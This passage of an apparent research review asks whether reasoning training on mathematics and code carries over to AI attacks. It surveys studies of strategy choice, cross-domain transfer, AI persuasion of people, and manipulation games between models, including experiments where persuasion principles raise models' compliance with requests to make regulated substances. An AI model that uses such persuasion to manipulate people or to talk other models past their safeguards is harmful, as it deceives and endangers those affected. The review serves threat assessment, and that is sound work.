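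Most of this evidence comes from problems that a model answers in a single response. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, studied questions that need two searches, where the second search depends on the result of the first. With 64 attempts per question, the original model solved 77 of 100 questions and the trained model solved 81. The trained model solved five questions that the original missed and missed one that the original solved, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It improved mostly at using the information it found, and Zhai and colleagues attribute the gain to a shift among strategies that the original model already had.

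Reasoning training seems mainly to change which strategies a model chooses. It can also enable the model to solve some new problems, especially when the training focuses on problems the model fails or includes a few worked solutions. All these experiments used fairly small open models, and the results could differ for the largest ones.

### A two-stage model of strategy choice

Cheng and colleagues developed a mathematical model of how a change in strategy choice spreads from trained problems to new ones. In their two-stage model, a language model first picks a strategy from a fixed list and then uses it to produce an answer:

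P(strategy and answer) = P(strategy, given the problem) × P(answer, given the problem and strategy)

A fixed list of numbers, called features, describes each problem, and each strategy has its own list of weights. A strategy's score is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight, and the language model picks high-scoring strategies more often. Training adjusts the weights. Since every problem uses the same weights, practice on one problem also changes which strategies the model tends to pick on others.

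The size of this change depends on the overlap between the two problems:

overlap = (new problem's features · trained problem's features) / (trained problem's features · trained problem's features)

The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The overlap is 1 if the problems have identical features and 0 if they share none. Suppose training on one problem quadruples the odds that the model searches ahead rather than answering from memory. On a new problem with an overlap of 0.5, the odds double, because 4^0.5 = 2. With an overlap of 0, they stay the same. Training on many problems multiplies the odds by one such factor for each problem.

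The result becomes simpler after long training. For a given new problem, a strategy's support is the sum of its overlaps with all the trained problems on which that strategy works. Let *S* be the set of strategies with the most support. The theorem shows that the language model ends up choosing only from *S*, and that it keeps its original preferences within that set:

P(strategy) after training = P(strategy) before / P(*S*) before, for strategies in *S*, and 0 for all others

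If *M* is the set of strategies that work on the new problem, the chance of choosing one that works is:

P(strategies in both *S* and *M*) before / P(*S*) before

Suppose that on some new problem a language model searches ahead 10% of the time, splits the problem into cases 30% of the time and answers from memory 60% of the time. Training reinforces the first two strategies equally, and answering from memory less. By the time the model no longer answers from memory, searching ahead has risen to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.30) = 25% and splitting into cases to 75%. The middle column below shows an earlier stage, when training has tripled the odds of each of these two strategies against memory.

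| Strategy | Before training | Partway | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching ahead | 10% | 16.7% | 25% |
| Splitting into cases | 30% | 50% | 75% |
| Answering from memory | 60% | 33.3% | 0% |

If only searching ahead works on the new problem, the language model is now two and a half times as likely to choose correctly on a single attempt. With 20 attempts, most of that gain disappears, because the chance of searching ahead at least once rises only from 88% to 99.7%. If only memory works, the chance of choosing correctly on each attempt falls from 60% to zero, so more attempts don't help. This matches the higher Pass@1 and lower Pass@N that Yue and colleagues found.

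Training can also appear to give a model a new ability when it only makes the model use an existing strategy more often. If training raises the probability of using a strategy from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 per attempt, the chance that the model uses it at least once in 1,024 attempts rises from about 10% to nearly 100%. A higher Pass@N (the chance of succeeding at least once in N attempts) therefore does not prove that the model has learned a new strategy.

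The theorem rests on strong assumptions:

- The features never change during training.
- The trained problems do not overlap with one another, although the result also holds under a weaker condition.
- The language model can learn to answer every trained problem correctly.
- Training proceeds in tiny steps until nothing changes, with a penalty for drifting from the original model that shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.

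To turn strategy choices into scores, Cheng and colleagues also assume that training does not change how well the language model carries out each strategy on the new problem.

Real training meets these conditions only roughly, and the limit is sensitive to small differences. In the example, searching ahead would end up with all the probability if it had slightly more support than splitting into cases. The partway column is probably a better guide to actual AI models, since developers stop training long before that limit. The model also assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it can show that changes in choice are enough to produce the observed patterns, but not that AI models never acquire new strategies.

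The two-stage model also predicts that supervised fine-tuning is more likely than reinforcement learning to suppress a strategy that another task needs. Fine-tuning on worked answers supports only the strategies those answers use, whereas reinforcement learning supports every strategy that leads to a right answer. Zhai and colleagues' results fit this prediction. When they fine-tuned the original model on expert solutions to the same training questions, it solved 73 of the 100 test questions, down from 77.

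### Strategies before and after training

Cheng and colleagues also looked for these shifts in real responses. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion parameters, on 48,000 mathematics problems. The original and trained versions each answered 240 mathematics, science and programming questions 16 times. GPT-5.6-Luna, a language model, described the main strategy in each response and grouped matching descriptions, without being told which version had written each response. A second language model checked the labels.

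The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, as expected from the two-stage model. However, 12.7% of the trained version's responses used a strategy absent from all 16 of the original's responses to the same question. In one programming question about finding nearby patterns in a text, all 16 original responses compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained version's responses used a faster search through a sorted list.

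These strategies were not necessarily new to the model, so the 12.7% figure does not show whether training added any. If the original version uses a strategy 5% of the time, there is a 44% chance that none of 16 responses will include it.

Training can also cause a model to lose a useful strategy. Cheng and colleagues trained another version on code as well as mathematics. One programming problem required adding up the differences between all pairs in a long list of numbers. The original model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, in at least one case by sorting the list first. The trained version never solved it, because every program it wrote was too slow. Across whole benchmarks, the researchers found both gains and losses outside the training domain.

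Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, tested strategy choice under tighter control. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model a short program and its output, and asked for two different inputs that would produce that output. The model could work backward through the program or try one input after another. After training, it worked backward in 85% of its responses and reached about 90% accuracy, even on programs it had not seen.

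The researchers then made the problems harder, for example by using longer outputs. On three of the four harder sets, the model worked backward less than half the time. It often listed possible inputs until it ran out of space. On programs whose inputs and outputs differed in length, its accuracy fell to 6%. So a model can learn a good strategy and use it reliably on familiar problems, but stop using it on harder ones.

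Pang and Wang trained another copy of the model on an equal mix of the original problems and problems with exactly one possible input. The new problems were not clearly harder, and they looked less like the difficult test problems, which asked for several inputs. But this copy worked backward almost twice as often on the harder sets and was much more accurate, probably because working backward is more dependable when there is only one answer. Superficial similarity between training and test problems can therefore be a poor guide to transfer.

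### What this predicts for attacks

Cheng and colleagues did not apply the two-stage model to attacks, so the predictions here are inferred from it. If reasoning training mainly changes which strategies an AI model chooses, it should improve attacks only when they need the same strategies that training on mathematics and code rewards. The AI model must also represent the attack as similar to problems it has practised, and be able to carry out the strategy it chooses.

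Training on mathematics probably makes a model better at finding flaws in software. Searching ahead, splitting a problem into cases and working backward from an output all help to trace how a program could go wrong, and Pang and Wang compare their task to tracing bugs. Persuasion is less likely to improve, because training on mathematics does not directly reward predicting how a person or another AI model will react. Under the two-stage model, any gain in persuasion should be small, and performance could fall if training favours strategies that ignore the other side, such as the fixed sequences of moves that fail in the game with ten stones.

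Attacks that depend on recalling a known weakness could also become less frequent if training favours working things out over remembering them. Their frequency is unlikely to fall to zero, as it does in the worked example, because in practice training stops well before the limit.

Even where the strategies match, an attacker who can retry freely gains less from a change in which strategies the model chooses. Training could help more with attacks that take many steps than this suggests. Zhai and colleagues found signs of new solutions in tasks where each step depends on the last, though their result was small.

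An attacker model that plans carefully against weak defences may fall back on trial and error against strong ones. Pang and Wang's model stopped using a good strategy when familiar problems became harder, and attacking a well-defended system is, in effect, a harder version of attacking a poorly defended one.

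## Measured transfer from mathematics, code and games to other tasks

Researchers have tested the second premise most carefully on harmless tasks, where controlled experiments are easiest. Reasoning training often improves performance on tasks it did not include, but it worsens performance on some others, and the same training can help one model and harm another.

### The same mathematics problems, two models

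Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT the same mathematics training, then ran both models on 14 tests in other subjects. On eight of the tests, one model's score rose while the other's fell, although a few of these changes were smaller than one percentage point.

The researchers also used supervised fine-tuning to train copies of both models to imitate 40,000 worked mathematics solutions from a larger Qwen model. The table shows percentage scores on the mathematics test MATH500 and five of the other tests. "RL" stands for reinforcement learning.

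| Test | Qwen, original | Qwen, RL | Qwen, imitation | Gemma, original | Gemma, RL | Gemma, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 87.7 | 80.9 | 82.9 | 80.3 |
| Planning questions (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 61.8 | 69.3 | 65.0 | 49.6 |
| Programming contests (CodeContests) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 11.9 | 24.4 | 21.0 | 6.9 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 56.1 | 38.1 | 35.9 | 32.8 |
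| Tool use | 30.9 | 22.7 | 4.1 | 43.3 | 52.6 | 9.3 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 22.0 | 69.3 | 68.1 | 23.9 |

The planning results matter most for this question. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised Qwen's score on the planning benchmark ACPBench by 11.8 points and lowered Gemma's by 4.3. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle that both models usually fail, Qwen's success rate per attempt rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, while Gemma's fell from 9.1% to 7.3%. When given 1,024 attempts at each problem, both models solved more BoxNet problems after training, and the share Gemma solved rose from 16% to 30%. Gemma could therefore solve a wider range of these problems, but less reliably.

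Unlike Qwen, Gemma had already been through instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Gemma also gained only two points on MATH500, compared with Qwen's 12. The difference in transfer may therefore reflect the models' earlier training as much as any other difference between them. Both models also did worse on a test of refusals, although the training problems had nothing to do with refusing requests. Qwen's score fell from 74.0% to 66.3% and Gemma's from 77.1% to 75.9%.

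*Does math reasoning improve general LLM capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with imitation. According to Cheng and colleagues, the paper found that reinforcement learning transfers more broadly and preserves more of the model's existing abilities. The newer results mostly agree. Imitation lowered Gemma's score on all 14 tests outside mathematics and Qwen's on ten. But Qwen did better on graduate-level science after imitation than after reinforcement learning, possibly because the worked solutions came from a related model. Both imitation-trained models scored exactly zero on two of the tests, so some of the losses probably reflect badly formatted answers rather than lost knowledge.

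### Which subjects gain from training on others

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) looked for patterns across six subjects. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, neither instruction-tuned, each on 3,000 problems from a single subject. The subjects were mathematics, code, science, logic, tables and simulation (working out a program's output or input without running it).

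Training on other subjects clearly raised the models' scores in mathematics, code and science. Scores in logic, simulation and tables barely rose unless the models trained on those subjects directly. The researchers suggest that the models had already learned a lot of mathematics, code and science in pre-training, which almost any reasoning training could then bring out. Even in mathematics and code, training on other subjects raised scores much more on the easier tests than on the harder ones.

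The difficulty of the training problems mattered too. When the team trained the 7-billion-parameter model on harder mathematics problems instead of a mixture, its score on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on HumanEval, a basic programming test, fell from 82.3% to 73.1%.

*When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar asymmetry with Qwen3-4B-Base. The researchers trained each copy of the model on 5,000 problems from one of four subjects. The logic problems were knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which the solver works out who is lying. The table shows how many percentage points each copy gained between the first and last steps of training.

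| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Other puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on logic improved mathematics scores almost as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics improved logic scores only a little. Some of these gains may have little to do with reasoning. Guessing on the science test, which is multiple choice with four options, would score about 25%, but the model started at about 10%, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. The copy trained on mathematics finished at 19.6%, still worse than guessing, so it may mainly have learned to present its answers properly.

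Formatting is less likely to explain the asymmetry itself. Cheng, Hao and colleagues kept training until scores stopped rising, so that the models had time to learn the format. They also found much the same pattern in the 32-billion-parameter model, which followed instructions better from the start.

Yang and colleagues also trained models on two subjects in sequence. Mathematics followed by science gave final scores of 83.3% in mathematics and 40.8% in science. The reverse order gave 77.8% and 25.4%. Science training alone gave 38.3% in science, so the later mathematics training undid much of the gain. A model trained on science, then mathematics, then logic scored only 63.8% in logic, even though logic came last. Mixing the three subjects gave 95.4%. Developers often train in several stages, and these results suggest that transfer measured after one stage may not hold after the next.

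### Disagreement about mathematics and code

*Can One Domain Help Others?* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that mathematics training made a model better at puzzles but worse at programming, even though mathematics and code might be expected to share strategies more than most subjects do. The model was Qwen2.5-7B without instruction tuning, trained on 10,000 mathematics problems. Its average score rose from 9.1% to 24.1% on two puzzle tests and fell from 67.5% to 60.6% on two programming tests.

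Both averages combine results that differ in important ways. The model improved from 70.1% to 82.0% on HumanEval but fell from 64.8% to 39.2% on MBPP, another test of basic programming. The MBPP prompts included three worked examples, while the HumanEval prompts had none, so the model may have become worse at using examples rather than at programming.

The puzzle result is also weaker evidence of transfer than it appears. Most of the gain came from Zebra, a set of logic-grid puzzles, where the score rose from 0.3% to 21.5%. Training on code raised the Zebra score further, to 31.2%, but made the model worse at knights-and-knaves puzzles. The instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 31.5% on Zebra with no extra training, so much of the Zebra gain probably came from learning to follow the puzzle's instructions. The rise on knights-and-knaves puzzles, from 17.9% to 26.7%, is better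 evidence of transfer, and the instruction-tuned version also improved on those puzzles, from 10.1% to 25.0%.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, reached the opposite conclusion about code. They compared 18 open models before and after reinforcement learning, using 16 tests. On average, the models gained 2.9 points in the subjects they had trained on and lost 3.2 points elsewhere. Twelve got worse outside their training subjects. Because these models had different developers and training methods, the researchers also ran a controlled experiment, training copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems in mathematics, code or general knowledge.

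In this experiment, mathematics training improved the 1.5-billion-parameter model's programming but lowered its scores on questions that call for knowledge and judgement in fields such as law and medicine. Overall, its performance outside mathematics fell by 1.8 points. The same training raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's performance outside mathematics by 1.4 points. Here too, the models had different starting points. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, so it may have had less to gain.

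The disagreement over code could come from differences in the models, the training problems or the tests. Li and colleagues used two programming tests, while Hu and colleagues used seven. Hu and colleagues argue that gains carry over between tasks that call for similar reasoning, as mathematics and code usually do, but mostly don't carry over to tasks that require interpreting ambiguous information. This fits the two-stage model's prediction that mathematics training should help more with finding software flaws than with persuasion.

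### Training on games

Several teams have tested whether training a model to reason through games helps it with other problems. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) present *Reasoning Gym*, a library of more than 100 programs that generate problems and check the answers. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one category of problem and tested them on others. Training on games raised the algebra score from 23.8% to 45.6% and the score in cognition, a category of pattern problems, from 11.6% to 24.7%.

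Training on algebra raised the games score only from 8.4% to 9.2%, and training on logic lowered it to 7.6%. Even training on other games raised the score on a held-out game only from zero to 3.3%, or fewer than two problems in 50. These games are puzzles with a checkable answer, so the model does not face an opponent.

*GlyphBench* presents games as grids of text symbols, and the model plays over many turns, choosing one action at a time. Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 single-player tasks from this collection. They used 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym to compare it with copies trained on 100 mathematics problems or 100 programming problems.

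| Training | Share of attempts correct on Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.0% |
| Programming | 59.0% |
| Mathematics | 62.3% |
| Single-player games | 63.5% |

The advantage of games over mathematics is only 1.2 points. This is larger than the researchers' margin of error, but that margin does not cover variation between training runs. A hundred mathematics problems is also a very small training set, so the result does not show that games are better than mathematics training as developers normally do it. On harder tests, training on games produced no clear change. Accuracy on recent mathematics competitions went from 78.6% to 78.4%. On two sets of real software-repair tasks, one score fell by 2.4 points and the other rose by 0.9, and chance could explain both changes.

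Only one of these projects, *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), trained a model against an opponent. It used self-play, in which one model plays both sides and so faces a stronger opponent as it improves. The model practised tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a simplified form of poker) and a negotiation game. Its reward was 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

One seat may have an advantage, so the researchers compared each reward with the running average for that game and seat:

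advantage = reward − average reward for that seat in that game

If the first player at tic-tac-toe averages a reward of 0.3 and the second −0.3, subtracting those averages from the reward of 1 for a win gives the first player an advantage of 0.7 and the second 1.3. The second player's win counts for more because it is more surprising. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing any reasoning.

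Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight tests, six of them in mathematics, rose from 34.0% to 44.5% after training. A copy trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model averaged 39.7%. The researchers then used a language model to label the reasoning. Late in training, Qwen worked through separate cases in 72% of its games and 71% of its mathematics solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. These figures fit the idea that training makes a strategy more common wherever it is relevant.

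A changing opponent seems to have been important. Another copy, trained only against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, raised its win rate from zero to 62.5% but improved less at reasoning, probably because it had learned to exploit that particular opponent. An attacker trained against a single fixed target could have the same problem.

### Tests against an opponent

None of the experiments in this section trains a model only on ordinary reasoning problems and then tests it against an opponent, though that form of transfer matters most for attacks. The comparisons of reasoning and non-reasoning models at chess and poker are suggestive, but those models differ in much more than reasoning training.

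The closest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who had several versions of Qwen3-4B play six games against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The original model won 18.7% of the time, and a version trained by self-play won 59.5%. An instruction-tuned version without the self-play training won 57.6%, so general training can clearly help against an opponent. But instruction tuning covers far more than mathematics and code, and the comparison cannot show which part helped.

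The original model also did worse at tic-tac-toe than a player choosing moves at random, winning 17.5% of its games while the random player won 24.5%. Poor planning alone is unlikely to explain this, so the model probably lost many games by returning invalid moves, as the weaker models did at chess. If so, some of the improvement came from learning to return valid moves rather than from better planning.

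Training against an opponent in one game did not reliably improve play in another. A copy of the model trained only on tic-tac-toe won 24.4% of its Kuhn poker games, compared with 21.5% for the original model, and a copy trained only on negotiation won 16.8%. Training on Kuhn poker raised the win rate at tic-tac-toe from 17.5% to 31.0%. If skill transfers this unevenly between simple games, there is little reason to assume that skill at mathematics transfers reliably to planning attacks.

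Researchers could test this directly by having the original and mathematics-trained versions of Qwen3-14B play the same newly generated card games against the same opponents, with a harness that accepts only valid moves.

### From small open models to frontier models

All the models in these training experiments have 32 billion parameters or fewer. Researchers use models of this size because they can afford to train them and can obtain the version from before reasoning training. Transfer in the largest commercial models could be stronger or weaker.

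Experiments on small models may overstate transfer. Many small models can't follow a test's format at first, and almost any training fixes this. Frontier models have already made these gains. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, self-play added 10.5 points to Qwen3-4B-Base's score, but only 2.0 to that of an instruction-tuned Llama model and 1.4 to that of a model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1.

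Most of the studies also use Qwen models, which respond unusually well to this kind of training. Cheng, Hao and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which Qwen improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random or wrong, an effect that was much weaker in other model families.

However, tests on small models may understate transfer, because a small model may choose a good strategy and then fail to carry it out. Frontier developers also train for longer and on a much wider range of tasks, and the wider range makes a new task more likely to resemble something the model has practised. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found that training on all six subjects together worked about as well in each subject as training on that subject alone, and sometimes better.

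The limited evidence does not suggest that transfer grows quickly with model size. Hu and colleagues found that larger models gained more in the subjects they were trained on, without a matching gain in other subjects. But the largest model they compared had 32 billion parameters, and frontier models differ from these in training as well as size.

### What training scores can predict

Progress in mathematics is easy to measure throughout training, but it predicts changes in other tasks poorly. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to their Qwen models' scores over the first 200 updates, then continued training to update 350 to test the curves' predictions. Programming and planning scores strayed further from the predictions than mathematics scores, which stayed close, even though the researchers had fitted separate curves to the programming and planning tests.

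Transfer is even harder to predict from the mathematics score alone, because planning can get worse while that score rises. Gemma's mathematics score rose, as Qwen's did, and only the planning tests showed that Gemma had become less reliable at planning. Reasoning training can also improve planning on tasks it never included, as it did for Qwen, so a developer has good reason to check whether it has improved attack planning. The check has to use the finished model and tasks that resemble the attacks in question.

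## Persuading people and persuading models

An attacker that has to get past a target through conversation must be able to persuade as well as plan, and the third premise of the argument for transfer relies on both abilities. In text conversations, language models now persuade people better than champion debaters do. There is much less evidence that their persuasiveness comes from reasoning, and success with people is weak evidence of success with other models.

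### Persuasion, manipulation and confusion

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) defines persuasion as an intentional effort to influence someone's opinions, beliefs or behaviour by appealing to their decision-making through communication. Rational persuasion does this openly, with arguments and evidence. Manipulation exploits the other party's decision-making covertly, for example through deception (inducing false beliefs). A fundraiser who explains what a donation would pay for is using rational persuasion. She is manipulating the donor if she deceives him by inventing a deadline, or if she says only true things but makes him feel too guilty to stop and think.

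Some attacks on AI models do not fit this definition. A string of meaningless characters can make a model mishandle a request, much as a malformed file can crash a program. The string gives the model no reason to comply, so skill at persuading people would not help an attacker find it. The line between persuading a model and confusing it is not always clear, because a model may accept an argument partly for its length.

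### What makes models persuasive to people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on people. In these experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final agreement between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

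| Change to the model or its instructions | Change in persuasive effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in pre-training | +1.59 |
| Selecting replies with a reward model, open models | +2.32 |
| Selecting replies with a reward model, commercial models | +0.63 |
| Fine-tuning on earlier persuasive conversations | +0.26 (could be chance) |
| Instructing the model to rely on facts and evidence | +2.29 |
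| Giving the model information about the participant | +0.43 |

The researchers trained the reward model on about 56,000 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, the language model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. This method only selects among replies the model can already write, yet it raised the persuasive effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9. That made the small model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

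The effect of scale was clear when the researchers gave every model the same chat training, but not among the companies' finished products. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably of equal size, differed by 3.5 points, more than the expected gain from a hundredfold increase in computation, so later training can matter a great deal. But neither version was a reasoning model, and the experiments did not test reasoning training.

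Across the instructions, each additional factual claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people who were paid extra for successful persuasion. The 1,242 participants either took a ten-question quiz or tried to steer a quiz taker towards an assigned answer, which was sometimes wrong. Quiz takers earned more for correct answers, so being misled cost them money.

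| Assigned answer | Quiz takers who chose it, Claude persuading | Quiz takers who chose it, person persuading |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 67.5% | 59.9% |
| Correct answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |

Many quiz takers would have chosen the correct answer without help, so the differences between Claude and the human persuaders are more informative than the rates themselves. Claude's advantage was largest when it was misleading people. Its influence weakened over repeated questions, while the human persuaders' did not. Some other comparisons have favored models and others have favored humans. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the results vary widely and that the context of the conversation explains much of the variation.

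*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several newer models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and researched them in advance. Many of the debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, but they still trailed by 4.1 points.

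The gap disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed. These limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Its usual replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, so its advantage seems to come from knowing a lot and writing quickly rather than from planning several turns ahead. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

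### Comparing models with and without reasoning

An early comparison found no gain from reasoning. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) describes a test in which people rated replies to posts on ChangeMyView, an online forum where users invite others to challenge their opinions. Replies by o1 and GPT-4o each had roughly an 80–90% chance of being rated higher than a randomly chosen human reply. In a separate test with short political messages, people preferred o1's to GPT-4o's in 47.1% of comparisons. OpenAI used a version of o1 without its final safety measures for the political messages because the finished model refused to write them.

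These two models differ in more than reasoning. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the same models with reasoning switched on and off. In its main factual test, a target model first answered a multiple-choice question correctly, and an attacker model then argued for a particular wrong answer. The attacker succeeded if the target switched to that answer.

When the target saw only the finished argument, reasoning lowered the attacker's average success rate by 8.7 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 2.4 points for Qwen3-32B, but raised it by 1.7 points for Hunyuan-7B. When the attacker also sent its written reasoning, its success rate rose by an average of 21 points. Much of that gain came from the added length. In a further test, adding the reasoning raised the success rate from 46.3% to 65.8%, but adding random tokens of the same length raised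 it to 61.6%. The content mattered somewhat, because adding another model's reasoning about the same question lowered the rate to 32.4%.

Reasoning helped the targets more consistently than it helped the attackers. Turning on reasoning in the target reduced attackers' success by an average of 3.4 points when they sent only the argument and 10.4 points when they also sent their reasoning. This supports the doubt behind premise 4, that progress in targets may cancel out progress in attackers. But like the chess experiments, this one does not isolate the effect of training models to reason.

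### Planning what to reveal

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) separated persuasion from planning. In its game, a persuader wants a target to choose proposal A from three policy proposals. The target initially prefers C because it does not know four of the nine relevant facts. Two particular facts would make it choose A, but if it knew all nine, it would choose B. The persuader therefore has to reveal those two and withhold the rest.

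The persuader could see what the target knew and valued in one condition, and had to find out by asking in the other. The target was either a person or a program that answered questions truthfully and always chose the best option given its information. Some of the people were assigned values, and others used their own. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal.

| Target | Knowledge and values | OpenAI's o3 | Human persuaders |
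|---|---|---|---|
| Program | shown | 65% | 22% |
| Program | hidden | 6% | 29% |
| People with assigned values | shown | 66% | 35% |
| People with assigned values | hidden | 51% | 34% |
| People with their own values | shown | 94% | 54% |
| People with their own values | hidden | 43% | 37% |

Against the program, o3 planned well when it had the necessary information but failed in the hidden condition, where it had to gather that information first. In that condition, human persuaders asked roughly six questions and revealed 2.5 facts per game, while o3 asked fewer than five questions and revealed more than five facts. Revealing too much made the program choose B. An attacker usually faces the hidden condition because it doesn't know in advance what the target will accept.

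o3 still persuaded about half of the people with assigned values when their knowledge and values were hidden. People often volunteered information, and they could accept the persuader's proposal when it was as good for them as their first choice, which the program never did. The results with people are less certain, because each rests on between 18 and 62 games and the researchers had to exclude more than half of the games they ran.

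Newer models may plan better. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) had models move characters and objects between rooms until the characters held specified beliefs, some of them false. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform the human participants. The characters only watched and moved as directed, so GPT-5 could control what they saw and did not have to question them. The task is therefore more like the condition in which o3 already did well, and the result doesn't show whether newer models are better at discovering what a target knows.

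### Games between models

OpenAI also used two games in which one model tries to manipulate another. In MakeMePay, the attacker plays a con artist and tries to get a donation from a target that has just received $100. In MakeMeSay, the attacker tries to get the target to say a secret codeword without the target working out what the word is. GPT-4o played the target in both.

OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* reports that GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, obtained a payment in 57% of its MakeMePay conversations and won 72% of its MakeMeSay games. In the earlier tests, o1 obtained a payment in 27% of conversations. Deep research, an OpenAI agent built on a reasoning model, won 24% of its MakeMeSay games, fewer than GPT-4o. In MakeMePay, it obtained payments less often than GPT-4.5 but collected 21% of the available money, more than GPT-4.5, which often asked for small sums.

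Dementaviciute and colleagues ran both games and seven other automated persuasion tests on 15 models, including several from 2026. Across the eight tests that gave reliable scores, the average correlation between two tests' rankings of the models was only 0.25. Scores on MakeMeSay tended to rise with general capability (a correlation of 0.58), but scores on MakeMePay did not (−0.04).

Part of the disagreement arose because some models were less willing to manipulate than others. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay, and the researchers scored each refusal as zero. On another test, which asked models to argue for false claims, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. When it argued for the claim, it convinced the target 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models. A very persuasive model can therefore score low on a manipulation test because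 it usually declines to manipulate.

### Human persuasion principles applied to models

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School tested whether principles that influence people also make models more likely to grant requests they should refuse. They used seven principles described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author, such as deference to authority and consistency with earlier commitments. For their first study, *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), they held 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini. The model complied with 33.4% of control prompts and 72.1% of prompts that used a principle.

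The follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), tested the reasoning models Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers asked each model for help making six regulated substances. They paired each persuasive prompt with a control of similar length, tone and context, and ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, persuasion principle and prompt type, or 126,000 in total. A language model graded how far each response complied, and its grades agreed well with those of two human raters.

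Average compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. It rose for all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of these increases were unlikely to be due to chance. The average gain per principle ranged from 7 to 36 points, but it also depended on how the researchers worded the principle, so they warn against ranking the principles by these results.

The gain was much smaller than in the first study, but reasoning may not explain the difference. The first study used an older, smaller model and an easier request, and neither study compared the same model with reasoning on and off. The models sometimes identified the persuasion attempt in their written reasoning, so reasoning may help a model resist, but it did not make these models immune.

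Meincke and colleagues suggest that models learn to respond to social cues by training on human text, in which people often defer to experts and keep their commitments. If so, appeals that work on people may also work on models. The results show that the target models were vulnerable to these appeals. But the researchers wrote the prompts themselves, so the study didn't test whether an attacker model could find and use the same appeals on its own.

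### From one audience to another

People and models agree much less about which particular arguments are convincing. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, collected 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, each with one reply that had changed the original poster's mind and one that had not. Eight models played the poster and judged whether each reply would change their view.

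The models' agreement with the real posters ranged from 0.079 to 0.178, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models agreed with one another considerably more. Longer replies were more likely to persuade both people and models, but replies that introduced new material were more likely to persuade people and less likely to persuade models. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) similarly found that human judges gave more weight to emotional resonance and model judges to structured logic. Both experiments asked models to judge persuasive text, and models may respond differently when someone is trying to persuade them.

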